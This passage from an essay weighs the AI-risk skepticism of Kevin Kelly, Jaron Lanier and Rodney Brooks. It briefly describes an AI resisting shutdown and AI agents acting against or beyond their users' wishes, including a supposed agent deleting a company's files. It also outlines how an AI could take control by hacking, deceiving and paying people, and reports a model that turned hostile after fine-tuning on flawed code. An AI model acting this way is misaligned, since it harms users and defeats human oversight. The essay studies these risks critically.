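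Kelly's case against thinkism has a bigger weakness as a reason to feel safe, which is that he devised it against people who hoped a superintelligence would cure them of death within a few years. It is a good argument against that hope, but an AI does not have to cure ageing, or even understand it, to take control away from people. It could use methods that are already known, such as breaking into computers, deceiving people and paying them to do things. If it did need to run slow experiments, it could wait, or get people to run them. If Kelly is right, a sudden takeover is less likely, but that is little reason to expect a slow one to fail.

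### Asteroids, predators and the will to live

The 2017 essay ended on a milder note than its title suggests. Kelly said he agreed with the wider aims of OpenAI and of the people who worry about superhuman AI, and that engineers should build friendly AIs with values that match ours. He called superhuman AI "a remote possible existential threat" worth considering, and compared it to an asteroid strike, which would be catastrophic and has a probability above zero. He argued that people should therefore support the B612 Foundation, a nonprofit that works to protect the Earth from asteroids, but shouldn't let the possibility of a strike govern what they do about climate change, space travel or city planning.

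Kelly held the same position after the pause letter and the extinction statement. In a June 2023 interview with Warp News, a site for optimistic technology news, he said the risk of AI wiping out humanity was above zero but too low to shape policy, and again compared it to an asteroid impact. He was glad for some people to work on it. He argued that intelligence alone does not make things happen, and that being smarter than a predator does not save a person who meets one. He added that the will of billions of people to survive outweighs any will to kill them.

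Kelly conceded that the danger is worth a few people's careers, which is more than the word "myth" in his famous title suggests. He had made the same concession and the same comparison six years earlier, so this was not a change of mind after ChatGPT. He held his position through the months when many AI researchers first went public with their fears.

The asteroid comparison is weak because we have no record of past superintelligences from which to estimate the risk from AI. For asteroids, geologists can date craters and astronomers can count the objects that cross the Earth's orbit. From these they estimate that an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives about once in 100 million years, or roughly a one in a million chance per century. Unlike an asteroid's path, the risk from AI also depends on how much companies invest, what they build and how carefully they build it, so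 we can infer very little about this century's risk from the fact that last century's was practically nil.

Kelly might reply that he meant the comparison only to show how to treat an unlikely catastrophe, whatever its exact odds. If so, asteroids are an awkward example for him, because governments acted without waiting for one to destroy a city. They paid for surveys that have found nearly all the largest ones near the Earth, and in 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

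The predator analogy works for a single encounter, since an unarmed physicist in a cage with a tiger will probably lose. But there are now only a few thousand wild tigers and more than eight billion people, and the tigers survive largely because people have decided to protect them. Humans exterminated the moa, the dodo and the great auk by hunting, clearing land and bringing in rats and pigs. They didn't need to be stronger or, in most cases, to want the species gone. Kelly could reply that people did this through tools, numbers and knowledge handed down over generations, which one clever individual lacks. That is true of a person, but engineers can copy an AI thousands of times, and an LLM starts out with most of what people have written.

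Those extinctions also suggest that a will to survive is not enough, since every moa behaved as though it wanted to live. The will helps in a conflict only if it leads to effective action, and people would first have to notice the danger, agree about it and still have some means of stopping it. The case for worry also doesn't depend on anything wanting to kill, as the opening steps of Bostrom's argument make clear.

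A better argument, close to Kelly's, is that AI runs on electricity, chips and buildings that people supply and maintain, so a system that killed everyone would soon stop working. As long as AI needs people in this way, we have some protection against extinction. We have less protection against losing control, because an AI could keep people alive and dependent on it. Both protections weaken as robots improve, though Kelly's bet against the basketball-playing robots suggests he expects this to take a while.

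### "We have time"

In his 2024 memo on The Technium, Kelly argued for patience, partly because each gain in reasoning costs exponentially more and partly because people adopt new technology slowly. He wrote that companies can't add AIs the way they hire staff, because they have to change their workflows and even their structure. Electrification brought similar changes a century ago, when motors and telephones eventually led to new kinds of offices and corporations. Kelly estimated that if AI stopped improving that day, organizations and households would still need five to ten years to absorb what they already had.

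The danger Kelly wants to play down does not depend on how quickly offices adopt AI, though he may be right that they will adopt it slowly. A laboratory can train and test a dangerous system before any customer has it, and an AI that breaks into computers does not have to wait for their owners to reorganize. Slow adoption gives workers time to adjust, but it gives safety researchers more time only if it also slows the laboratories.

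In the same memo, Kelly argued that concern about AI should be in proportion to its actual harms and benefits. He called the real harms "almost nil" and the imagined ones "astronomical". By his count, only several hundred people had lost their jobs to AI by 2024, mostly translators and some help-desk staff. He wrote that "doomers" hype AI more than almost anyone, by claiming that its intelligence can escalate instantly and by asking for rules against harms they imagine. He also opposed any single system of rules for AI. Governments have different programs for airplanes, toasters, X-rays and rockets, and he thought they should have different programs for different kinds of AI too.

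Kelly's list of machines does not fit well with his rule about harm. In most countries, an airliner has to pass inspection before it carries passengers, and a rocket needs a license before launch. Kelly could answer that regulators wrote many of those rules after crashes, based on evidence rather than imagination. That is a good defense of learning from harm, which is how people made flying safe. But it depends on people being able to investigate a crash and change the rules afterward. If the first serious harm from AI is a permanent loss of control, nobody will be able to do that.

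Kelly is more cautious about the technologies he uses himself. In *Kevin Kelly on Advice, Travel, and Tech (Ep. 178)*, an April 2023 episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked which technologies he would refuse. Kelly said he wouldn't be among the first to connect his brain to a computer, though he might do it "if my friends all used it and they lived." He called this the Amish method: watching how a technology affects other people's lives before adopting it. He also said he would be very hesitant about altering genes that people pass on to their children. The Amish method works because other people go first and the watchers can still decline, which wouldn't be possible with a superintelligence because it would affect everyone from the start.

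Kelly returned to regulation in January 2026 in The Technium's *The Unpredicted vs the Over-Expected*. He contrasted AI with the internet, which science fiction failed to foresee. Novelists and filmmakers had imagined AI for a century, almost always as a disaster, and he thought this partly explained why the public was wary of it. He called attempts to regulate AI "before it is even operational" premature and unlikely to work, because no one knows what harms or benefits it will bring. He proposed spending the next decade imagining what could go right.

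Kelly may be right about where much of the public's fear comes from, but the fear could still be justified. And if nobody knows what harms AI will bring, we can't assume they will be small. His position on regulation has hardened since 2017, when he said that an unlikely catastrophe should not guide policy as a whole but endorsed the aims of the people who worried about it. By 2026 he was arguing against making any rules until the harms are known.

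Other things Kelly wrote in 2026 make it harder to be sure that there is time. A reader of his Substack objected that a singularity was never about the rate of progress, and that conditions can change abruptly even when underlying growth is smooth, as in a phase transition. An unsigned reply, apparently from Kelly, conceded the point, agreeing that "we could have a phase transition any day now". But the exchange was about the Singularity rather than extinction, and a quick reply to a reader deserves less weight than an essay.

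In his August essay on The Technium, Kelly wrote that without a theory of intelligence "we can never predict what AI will do", and that such a theory may well be necessary for "real alignment", meaning AI that reliably has the values people want it to have. For now, he said, engineers were pursuing alignment by "unscientific trial and error." If he is right about thinkism, they cannot do much better by thinking harder. They will need experiments on real systems, and those take time. That is a reason to begin early, and to worry if the systems are improving faster than the experiments progress.

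### One in a million or one in ten

Kelly has said that the risk is above zero but too low to guide policy, which leaves a wide range of possible probabilities. Suppose, using invented figures, that governments could cut the risk that AI kills everyone this century by a tenth by spending $100 billion on safety. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by eight billion, and the program would reduce that number by a tenth.

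| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 800 | $125 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 800,000 | $125,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | 80 million | $1,250 |

American agencies commonly value a life at $10 million or somewhat more when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. By that standard, the program is not worth the money in the top row, where the risk is about that of a giant asteroid, but is well worth it in the other two rows. It breaks even at a risk of about 1 in 80,000. That break-even risk would be far lower if we counted the future generations who would never be born.

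Some people who study the subject put the risk well above anything in the table. A researcher who has studied how people might gradually lose power to AI writes in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) that complete disempowerment and extinction "could be more likely than not". The researcher calls for an international ban on developing more powerful systems.

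Kelly reasonably objects to this kind of arithmetic. If a small probability multiplied by eight billion lives can justify a large expense, then anyone who can imagine a catastrophe can demand money to prevent it, and no budget would be large enough. Remote harms are easy to imagine, so policymakers have to ignore some of them. The table also leaves out the harms of restrictions, such as possible delays to new medicines, although by Kelly's own argument these medicines would have arrived slowly anyway.

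The objection is strongest when nobody can explain how the catastrophe would happen, or when its probability is tiny. Bostrom does explain how it would happen, and Kelly accepts more of the early steps in that argument than he did in 2017. To show that the program in the table isn't worth the money, Kelly would need good reason to put the risk below 1 in 80,000. Asteroid researchers can defend a figure that low with evidence from craters and telescopes, but Kelly wrote in August that we have no theory for predicting what AI will do.

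## What does Jaron Lanier mean by saying there is no AI?

Kelly has conceded a good deal about what AI can do, and relies on the world changing slowly to keep people safe from it. Lanier's argument depends much less on how capable the machines are. He has said for more than 25 years that people misdescribe a useful technology when they call it an intelligence, and that much of the danger comes from the misdescription. When he says there is no AI, he means that ChatGPT is not a new being, though he accepts that it works. On this view, the tool view, what looks like a mind is the writing, pictures and code of a great many people, recombined by a program, and we should never understand it as a creature.

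### A belief system with owners

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) attacked beliefs he found among his friends in computing. The most dramatic was that computers would soon, perhaps by 2020, become masters of matter and life, after which being human would be impossible or very different. He named Kelly as one of the writers who had expressed such ideas most dramatically. Kelly, Brand and Brooks all replied on Edge, where the essay appeared.

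Lanier based one of his arguments on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. If the judge can't, people usually conclude that the computer has become intelligent, but Lanier pointed out that the judge may have become stupid instead. He thought this happened every day. Americans took out loans they didn't need in order to raise the credit ratings that crude programs calculated, and this foolish behavior made the software look smart. He concluded that AI is "better understood as a belief system instead of a technology", and he made the same argument about GPT in 2023.

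The argument is good only where a human impression is the sole test, as when someone decides that a chatbot loves them. Credulity can't make a broken program run or get a false proof past a proof checker, and AI now writes working programs and has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove.

Lanier's other argument in 2000 was that software is bad and doesn't get better. Computers doubled in speed about every 18 months, but programs grew bloated and broke easily. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken an hour to index his files, while his new and far faster one took all night. He joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from the robots. He reasoned that someone would have to write the software that made computers superintelligent, and that people had given "absolutely no evidence of being able to write such software."

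Lanier's claim that bad software holds machines back came closest, of all his claims, to a forecast of what machines would be able to do. It has aged badly because engineers found a way around the obstacle. LLMs got their abilities, including the ability to write software, from training on data rather than from code written by hand. Lanier no longer makes the argument. In *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, an undated essay from USC Annenberg, he opens his case by observing that AI has made programmers more productive.

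In *The Myth Of AI* (2014), Lanier asked who gains from the belief in AI, using translation as his example. Researchers tried and failed for three decades to write a compact program that could translate using two dictionaries. In the 1990s, a team at IBM and others succeeded by matching new documents, phrase by phrase, against an enormous collection of existing human translations. Because slang and news change daily, the companies have to keep gathering fresh examples from millions of translators, who don't know about it and receive nothing. The companies then hide the translators' role by giving the result a name and a personality, such as Siri or Cortana.

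Lanier said that translation systems can't work without human translators, unlike cars, which made buggy whip makers unnecessary. Yet translators' pay was collapsing. He compared the arrangement to religions in which laborers built pyramids for a god and a priesthood enjoyed the benefits. In his comparison, people now give their work to "the AI", and whoever owns the biggest computers collects the money. The belief in AI also has an end of days, when a supreme being arrives that people can only hold in awe.

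Lanier's economic argument holds up better than his comparison of AI beliefs to religion. An idea can enrich its promoters or sound religious and still be true. People who feared nuclear war also spoke of an end of days, and the missiles were real. To show that superintelligence is a fantasy, Lanier would need an argument about machines, but he has dropped his earlier one about bad software and offered little to replace it. He has not changed the religious comparison. *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (Boran, 2026) describes a StarTalk episode in which he said that people talk of creating a god because they are young, male and highly paid, and think they are the center of the universe. He added that he had been much the same at 20.

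### Wikipedia with statistics

*There Is No A.I.*, published in The New Yorker in April 2023, made Lanier's slogan famous, though he had already written that "there is no AI" in Tablet magazine that January. The following account of his argument is based on long extracts in NAB Amplify, a trade site for broadcasters.

1. A large model is a computer program that mashes up work done by people.
2. What is new is that engineers can now guide and constrain the mash-up, so that the results are usable and often striking.
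3. The most accurate name for such a system is therefore a form of social collaboration.
4. People who picture a creature stop looking for the contributors, and lose their best means of explaining and controlling what the system does.
5. We will manage the technology better if we assume that there is no such thing as AI.

Lanier's favorite comparison is with Wikipedia, which many people wrote and nobody mistakes for a person. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, a two-part episode of the podcast Beauty at Work released around New Year 2026, he described a model like ChatGPT as a version of Wikipedia "with a bunch of statistics added". But he also thinks Wikipedia taught the industry to blend contributors into a single anonymous voice. He prefers the Talmud, in which each generation of commentators has its own place on the page, so readers can always see who is speaking.

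He also said on Beauty at Work that the two ways of looking at a model are equally good, like an optical illusion that a viewer can see as either of two pictures. In the USC Annenberg essay he called them equivalent from a strict technical point of view. If both descriptions fit the same machine, "there is no AI" is advice about how to talk, and someone who talks about AI as a creature is making an unwise choice rather than a factual mistake.

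Lanier sometimes makes a stronger claim than this. In May 2023 he told UnHerd that language models "don't actually represent ideas" and that they contain no meaning. Evidence since then about what is inside the models has gone against him. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, found a pattern of activity in one of its models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the bridge came up in English, in another language or in a photograph. When they strengthened the pattern, the model kept bringing up the bridge, even when it was irrelevant. Philosophers can argue about whether this amounts to having an idea, but the pattern certainly represents something.

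The claim that models consist of people's work is also less complete than it was. In the USC Annenberg essay, Lanier explains that a program first learns to recognize patterns, such as whether a picture shows a cat. Engineers repeat this on an enormous scale, with as much of the internet as they can get. Then they run the process in reverse, starting from random specks and keeping whatever changes make the picture look more like a cat playing a mandolin. This roughly describes an image generator, but it fits ChatGPT less well, since a language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It also leaves out a kind of training that companies now use heavily, in which the model produces most of the material itself by attempting thousands of math and programming problems, and engineers reinforce whatever reasoning reached the right answer.

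AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, is a purer case. In 2017 it learned to play chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Lanier could still call it a human product, since people invented chess and wrote the program. But it learned from no human games, so there are no human players to credit for its moves.

### What he said about extinction

In the New Yorker essay, Lanier also concedes that his attitude "doesn't eliminate the possibility of peril", because however people think about the new technology, they could still design and operate it badly, in ways that could hurt us "or even lead to our extinction." Many summaries of his views omit this concession.

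In September, Semafor's *Bottom Line* (2023), a notice for an Al Jazeera interview, carried the headline that artificial intelligence "is not a threat to humans" and summed up Lanier's position as "Humanity has nothing to fear." The notice did not put either phrase in quotation marks. But Landymore's *VR Pioneer Warns That AI Could Drive Us All Insane* reports that in a Guardian interview that March, Lanier found the question of whether AI will take over the world ridiculous, then said that people might die "through insanity, essentially."

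"I'm not anti-doomist," Lanier said in a long interview with UnHerd, and later, "I think we could confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code." He rejects the idea that a machine will pursue its own aims and overpower us, but he takes seriously the possibility that people will destroy themselves with the machine's help. His model for this is social media, where very simple algorithms made people slightly more vain, paranoid and irritable, which was enough to change politics. He expects the new systems to have the same effect more strongly if people trust them too much.

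Lanier has held his position that the danger lies in human behavior. He doesn't say AI is safe, but he isn't a convert either. He had already spoken of extinction before ChatGPT came out, so his concession in the New Yorker was not a change of mind.

Lanier was equally consistent about the pause letter, telling UnHerd that he didn't sign it because it treated the technology as an alien entity, which nobody knows how to regulate. He also said that the outcomes in The Matrix and Terminator would become "vanishingly unlikely" if people used the technology well and treated it as a human project. But his main complaint about the AI industry is that it doesn't treat the technology that way, so by his own reasoning the reassurance doesn't yet apply.

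### Paying the people in the model

Lanier's practical proposal is data dignity. Whenever a model produces something valuable, a system would identify the people whose contributions influenced it most and credit or pay them. Lanier had campaigned for years before ChatGPT for people to be paid for their data, and after 2022 he gave the idea a second purpose, explaining how models behave. In a September 2023 talk at Berkeley, summarized in Chartable's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI*, he proposed doing this by calculating the relative influence of specific inputs. If a chatbot threatened a user, for example, the explanation might be that it was imitating a soap opera or fan fiction.

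Dividing the credit is harder than it first appears. Suppose a customer pays $10 for a watercolor of a cat under a parachute. The company keeps $4, and the other $6 goes to contributors. The model learned this style of watercolor only from Ana's paintings. Ben and Cleo each supplied photographs of parachutes, and the two sets were so similar that either one would have been enough.

The obvious method is to remove each person's work in turn and pay them according to what is lost. The model can't make the picture without Ana's work, so she gets $6. Ben and Cleo each get nothing, because removing one's parachutes still leaves the other's, even though the model needs parachutes from at least one of them to make the picture.

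Economists have a better method, the Shapley value. If the three contributors arrived one at a time, they could do so in six different orders. In each order, the $6 goes to the person whose arrival first makes the picture possible. When Ana arrives first, the next photographer completes the picture, which is Ben in one order and Cleo in the other. In the remaining four orders, a photographer arrives first and Ana completes it. Averaged over all six orders, Ana gets $4, and Ben and Cleo get $1 each.

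Twenty contributors can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways. Strictly, testing what a group of them could do without the rest means training a new model on their work alone, and training a leading model costs many millions of dollars. Nobody can do the full calculation exactly for a real system, so researchers estimate the result.

By 2025, researchers' estimates of how training data influenced a model's answers had become useful, though not for deciding how much to pay the people who produced the data. In 2023 a team at Anthropic estimated which training passages had most influenced particular answers from several language models. One answer was a plea not to be shut down, and in the largest model the passages behind it related to survival instinct and AIs with human emotions, so Lanier's guess about fan fiction was a good one. In late 2024 a Google team traced answers through the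 full training set of a mid-sized model and found that the passages with the most influence on a factual answer were often not the ones that stated the fact. In April 2025 the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which takes seconds to find text in a model's training data that matches its answer word for word. It works for the institute's own models because their training data are public, but a match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer.

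The makers of the leading commercial models keep most of their training data secret, so outsiders can't check them in this way. The sources that a chatbot lists under an answer are usually web pages it has just looked up, so they don't show what it was trained on. Payments so far have been calculated much more crudely. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, about $3,000 a book, regardless of whether a book had influenced anything Claude wrote.

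Data dignity would probably pay most people little. If AI companies set aside $10 billion a year and divided it equally among a billion people who have posted online, each would get $10 a year. Lanier seems to accept this. According to NAB Amplify, he wants to start with the most distinctive and influential contributors and expects unions and guilds to bring in more people over time.

Lanier now also argues more firmly for data dignity and expects more from it. In 2014 he argued that leaving the translators unpaid was an economic injustice. By 2026, according to Boran's account of the StarTalk episode, he was arguing that opening the black box and dealing with the human contributions inside would also help people address hallucination, poor quality and weak security. Research on tracing supports part of this newer claim, since tracing helps explain some strange model behavior.

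### Companions, agents and angels

In his writing since 2023, Lanier has applied the same view to newer products. In *How to Picture A.I.*, a New Yorker essay of March 2024, he complained that even words like "intelligence" and "training" convey nothing about the technology's weaknesses. NAB Amplify quotes his warning that people who can't understand how a technology works "risk succumbing to magical thinking".

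A year later, in March 2025, Lanier took up artificial companions in a New Yorker essay called *Your A.I. Lover Will Change You*. Its title resembles his old objection to the Turing test, that the judge may be the one who changes. He had told UnHerd in 2023 that companies make it more likely that something really bad will happen when they sell a chatbot as an intelligent companion that people can date and trust.

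Discussing AGI in late 2025, Lanier said that people who believe computers can become "arbitrarily smart" commit a great fallacy because they assume that people will stay the same in the meantime. He called this a horrible thing to believe. People do adapt, but they may not adapt fast enough. Chess players have learned a great deal from computers and play better than their predecessors, but the gap between them and the best programs has still grown.

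Lanier explained what the machines can do differently when he spoke at Brown University in April 2026. Brown University's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI* (2026) reports that he described a language model as a rather simple thing that does statistics on the order of words, and was surprised that this works so well. He suggested that there must be more going on in natural language than we realize. He may be right, but his explanation also shows why no achievement by a machine is likely to change his view that AI is a tool, since he can always credit the people whose language it learned.

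Lanier's remarks about autonomous systems have mostly concerned responsibility. In 2000 he dismissed "intelligent agents" as the latest brand name for badly designed software. In January 2026 he debated Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI company SingularityNET and is far more willing to extend empathy to machines. *Goertzel & Lanier clash over AI autonomy & control* (Salmon, 2026) quotes Lanier as saying, "Society cannot function if no one is accountable for AI". He also denied that LLMs are a form of life.

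The point about accountability is sensible, and it becomes more important as agents do more without supervision. But it doesn't depend on seeing AI as a tool. The law often holds owners responsible when their dogs bite someone, which doesn't require denying that a dog has a will of its own.

Lanier now spends more time mocking people who predict an AI catastrophe than discussing the danger. In the second part of the Beauty at Work conversation, he described AI developers who announce that they are building something that will kill everybody and then ask for more money. He blamed the films they grew up with. At Brown he made fun of the "super alien angel" that is supposed to save us or kill us, but said he was "kind of down with" the technology at the core. He took the same line in the May and June podcasts. His interview with This Is The World was titled *They're Creating a Future Nobody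 Wants*, and on StarTalk he again presented AI as a collaboration.

Lanier made a more practical proposal in the Existential Hope episode. According to the summary in Foresight Institute's *The AI future where humans get paid to be creative*, he suggested an approach to AI safety based on multi-factor authentication, as when a bank asks for a password and then sends a code to the customer's phone. A thief who defeats one check still has to defeat another, independent one. Applied to AI, this would presumably mean that no system could do anything important without independent confirmation. Researchers who fear that AI will escape human control have proposed similar safeguards because the system might be working against its users.

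### Whether the name changes the machine

Calling a system a tool does not determine how it will behave. George Dvorsky raised an early version of this objection in 2014, in Gizmodo's *The Myth of AI Is More Harmful Than AI Itself*. He found Lanier's essay provocative but insisted that there was "nothing 'fake' about AI posing an existential risk", and hoped that such discussions wouldn't distract people from work to prevent a catastrophe. He gave no argument for this claim, though it isn't hard to make one.

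In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier had asked his audience to imagine cheap drones that fly around killing people, sent either by disaffected teenagers or by an AI. He thought the sender made no difference, because the drones do the killing and society has to control them either way. But the sender matters a great deal. Police can arrest teenagers, and teenagers get bored, grow up and fear prison. A capable AI might do none of these things, and could keep looking for a way around every new restriction. Lanier added that no algorithm was good enough to run the drones "for the time being", which becomes less reassuring as algorithms improve.

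Tracing behavior to its human sources doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose an agent deletes a company's files as if it were continuing a story about a rebellious computer. Lanier would be right that a novelist's work lies behind the act and that there is no demon in the machine, but the files would still be gone. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft who has written with Lanier, said on Beauty at Work that corporations, religions and democracies are superintelligences. Each is a collaboration of people, yet a corporation can do things that hardly any of its members want.

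Lanier argues that how engineers describe AI shapes how they design it. He gave UnHerd the example of the Boeing 737 Max, whose flight-control software caused two crashes that killed 346 people. He said the software itself was probably useful and blamed the disasters on "the surrounding stuff": how Boeing sold it, documented it and trained pilots to use it. Similarly, he argues, engineers who think of AI as a creature will try to talk it into being kind, like a person bargaining with a genie. Those who think of it as a collaboration will look at the data, remove malicious or incompetent sources, and take responsibility for the result.

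Lanier is right that such choices matter. But everyone at Boeing regarded the software as a tool, not a creature, and it still pushed the nose down repeatedly on bad readings from a single sensor while the pilots fought to pull it up. Regarding it as a tool would not have saved them, though better engineering and honest manuals might have.

Research on choosing training data partly supports Lanier. In 2025, researchers removed material relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data, and the model stayed largely ignorant of the subject even after considerable efforts to teach it. In another experiment that year, a team trained a version of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model began telling people, in conversations unrelated to code, that AIs should enslave humans, though nothing in the examples suggested this. Engineers can choose the data,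 as Lanier recommends, but they often have to experiment to find out what effect it will have.

His advice could also make people careless. Someone who thinks of an agent as a tool may readily give it passwords and a credit card, whereas someone who suspects it has aims of its own will limit its access and watch what it does. Lanier has given examples, but no systematic evidence, that the tool view leads engineers to safer designs. He has hardly changed that view during a period in which agents have sometimes acted against their users' wishes.

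Lanier is unusually well placed to influence the designers. He works in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest backers. He told UnHerd that he and Microsoft had agreed that he can say what he thinks but doesn't speak for the company. His view is comfortable for Microsoft because it faults the culture around AI and not the technology Microsoft sells, although data dignity would cost the company a great deal if anyone adopted it. Lanier also said that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had really liked the New Yorker essay and said he mostly agreed with it, but OpenAI kept trying to build AGI and kept using that term.

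## How does Rodney Brooks score his own predictions?

Brooks's forecasts are easy to check against events, unlike Lanier's view of AI as a tool. *My Dated Predictions* (2018), published on 1 January 2018, contains three tables of forecasts, on cars, on AI and robotics, and on spaceflight. Every forecast has a date or time limit. Brooks promised to review them each January until 2050, when he will have just turned 95. The first review was *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (2019), and by January 2026 he had published eight.

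Brooks complained that physicists, entrepreneurs and academics were making wild predictions about AI and faced no consequences for being wrong. He based his own dates on how much of the engineering was already done. A technology that was already on sale and needed only improvement might spread soon. One that existed only as prototypes was a long way off, and one that nobody had shown even in a laboratory was further off.

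Brooks then added time for people to adopt a new technology. In 1996 engineers defined IPv6 to replace the internet's existing addressing system, which was running out of addresses. In 2014 the old system still carried 99 percent of the traffic. Brooks admitted that by his own rules he would have expected everyone to switch by about 2010.

### Labels and colors

A forecast that Brooks labeled NET 2025 (no earlier than 2025) is right if the event does not happen before 2025. A forecast labeled BY 2025 is right if the event happens by the end of 2025. NIML, "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050. Some forecasts have both a NET and a BY date, which together set a window for the event.

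Each January, Brooks color-codes the predicted dates that he can judge. *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) explains the code. Green means he was right. Tomato red means he was too pessimistic, because the technology came sooner than he said it could. Dark blue means he was too optimistic, because a BY date passed without the predicted event. A paler blue marks NET ("no earlier than") dates that were right at first but look too optimistic years later because the event still hasn't happened.

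In the same review, Brooks rejected Covid as an excuse for missed forecasts. He argued that every technology runs into something unexpected, and that people who promise things too soon have failed to allow for it. This rule is strict for someone who promises a product by a certain date, but it has little effect on Brooks, because most of his forecasts say "no earlier than" (NET) a given date and unexpected delays make them more likely to be right.

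### Fourteen rows on AI and robotics

Several rows of Brooks's AI table concern the reputation of deep learning, the dominant method in AI when he wrote. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers on large numbers of examples. The verdicts below are his own, from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), earlier reviews, and *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026).

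| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Academics grumble about the limits of deep learning | BY 2017 | Right |
| The technical press reports on those limits | BY 2018 | Right |
| The popular press has stories that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Right |
| Venture capitalists realize that a good investment needs more than deep learning | NET 2021 | Too pessimistic |
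| People agree on the "next big thing" beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right |
| Press and researchers stop measuring progress by the Turing test and Asimov's fictional laws of robotics | NET 2022 | Right |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |
| A robot can get around almost any US home | Lab demo NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | Lab date right, others open |
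| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | Right, called early |
| A robot carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demo NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | Both right, the second called early |
| A conversational agent keeps long-term context and avoids repetitive patterns | Lab demo NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Too optimistic |
| An AI system has an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open |
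| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
| A robot has a real idea of its own existence, or understands people as a six-year-old does | NIML | Open |

Six of the fourteen rows are about what academics, reporters and investors would come to think, and another six are about robots. Only the other two, on the conversational agent and the mouse-level system, cover anything else an AI might do.

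Some of Brooks's predictions about opinion were very easy. He published the first on 1 January 2018 with the date BY 2017, and noted beside it that the grumbling had already started. He also predicted that the popular press would say the era of deep learning was over. This was a real forecast, but he graded it generously. In January 2020 he thought reporters had not quite said it. A year later he marked the forecast right because some outlets, such as The Economist, had accepted the weaker claim that deep learning had been oversold. The reporters turned out to be wrong when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is built on deep learning, less than two years later.

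He was harder on himself about his prediction for venture capitalists, who saw through the hype sooner than he had expected. He admitted that he had made the prediction out of frustration with them and called it "stupid of me."

His rows about robots are his best, as one would expect from someone who has built and sold so many. In January 2026 he reported that suction grippers had become much better at picking objects out of jumbled piles, but that hands with fingers had improved very slowly. Nobody had shown a robot that could carry a package from the street into a house. A few laboratories had shown robots that did a single task in caring for the elderly, but none had anything like a general helper.

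The home robot prediction is less clear-cut. Brooks found no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could cope with clutter and even a single step. But he refused to count small four-legged robots, because they flail their legs fast enough to be unsafe around children and can do nothing but scramble. Four-legged robots have climbed stairs for years, and his 2018 prediction was only about a robot that could get around a house. He added the requirements that it do chores and be safe around children afterward, though both are sensible for a product.

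He also raised the standard for the conversational agent, this time making his own forecast look worse. Brooks (2024) said in January 2024 that half of this forecast had come true, since people could now talk aloud to ChatGPT and it did not fall into recognizable patterns. The other half had not, because the model remembered nothing beyond the current conversation. Two years later he concluded that he had been too optimistic. He wrote that the agent would need a memory of past events and probably a model that kept updating itself, so that it "talks like it understands the flow of human worlds".

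By then, however, ChatGPT had been storing notes between conversations for more than a year, and in 2025 OpenAI also let it use a user's earlier chats. A very widely used product was therefore retaining context for months at a time in the year Brooks had named. Under his 2018 wording, he could have counted the prediction as a success. He lost a point by reading it more strictly, although that reading also supported his general view that AI moves slowly.

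The last three rows will be hard to judge. Beside the mouse row, Brooks wrote that he would need a whole new blog post to explain what he meant, and that note was still there in January 2026. A reader named Tony questioned the dog row soon after the list came out. The row requires only that the robot *seem* like a dog, so developers could take shortcuts, and Tony thought people might have a pet-like experience with a robot within five years. Brooks answered that dogs are remarkably dexterous with their paws, mouths and tongues. That is true, but the row doesn't mention dexterity. The remaining row requires a robot with a "real idea" of its own existence. A chatbot can already discuss its own existence at length, and Brooks gave no test for whether a robot has a real idea of its existence or can only talk about it.

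### Language models as the next big thing

Brooks's most successful forecast about AI itself was that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already published papers on it. He assumed another would come soon because neural networks had been the next big thing three times, and several other methods had also been the next big thing.

Before ChatGPT, Brooks did not think language models would be the next big thing in AI beyond deep learning. In January 2021 he listed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, among the "overhyped stupidities". A year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) discussed the ideas that were exciting his colleagues, including transformers, the network design behind modern language models, and foundation models, large models that companies adapt to many uses. All of them seemed to him to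 derive from deep learning. If the field produced nothing else, he wrote, he would be terribly disappointed and would probably have to give himself "a bad grade on this prediction."

ChatGPT came out eleven months later. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) told readers, "Calm down people." He wrote that AI was not about to become super powerful or end the world. His candidate for the next big thing was now neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with older programs that manipulate symbols, though he doubted that it would last. He also predicted, without giving a date, that language models "may find a niche" but were not the foundation for generally intelligent systems.

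A year later he said he had been right. He argued that language models were indisputably the next big thing, that they had become so in 2023, and that the main paper behind them, *Attention Is All You Need*, dated from 2017. He admitted that he had been somewhat lucky with both dates.

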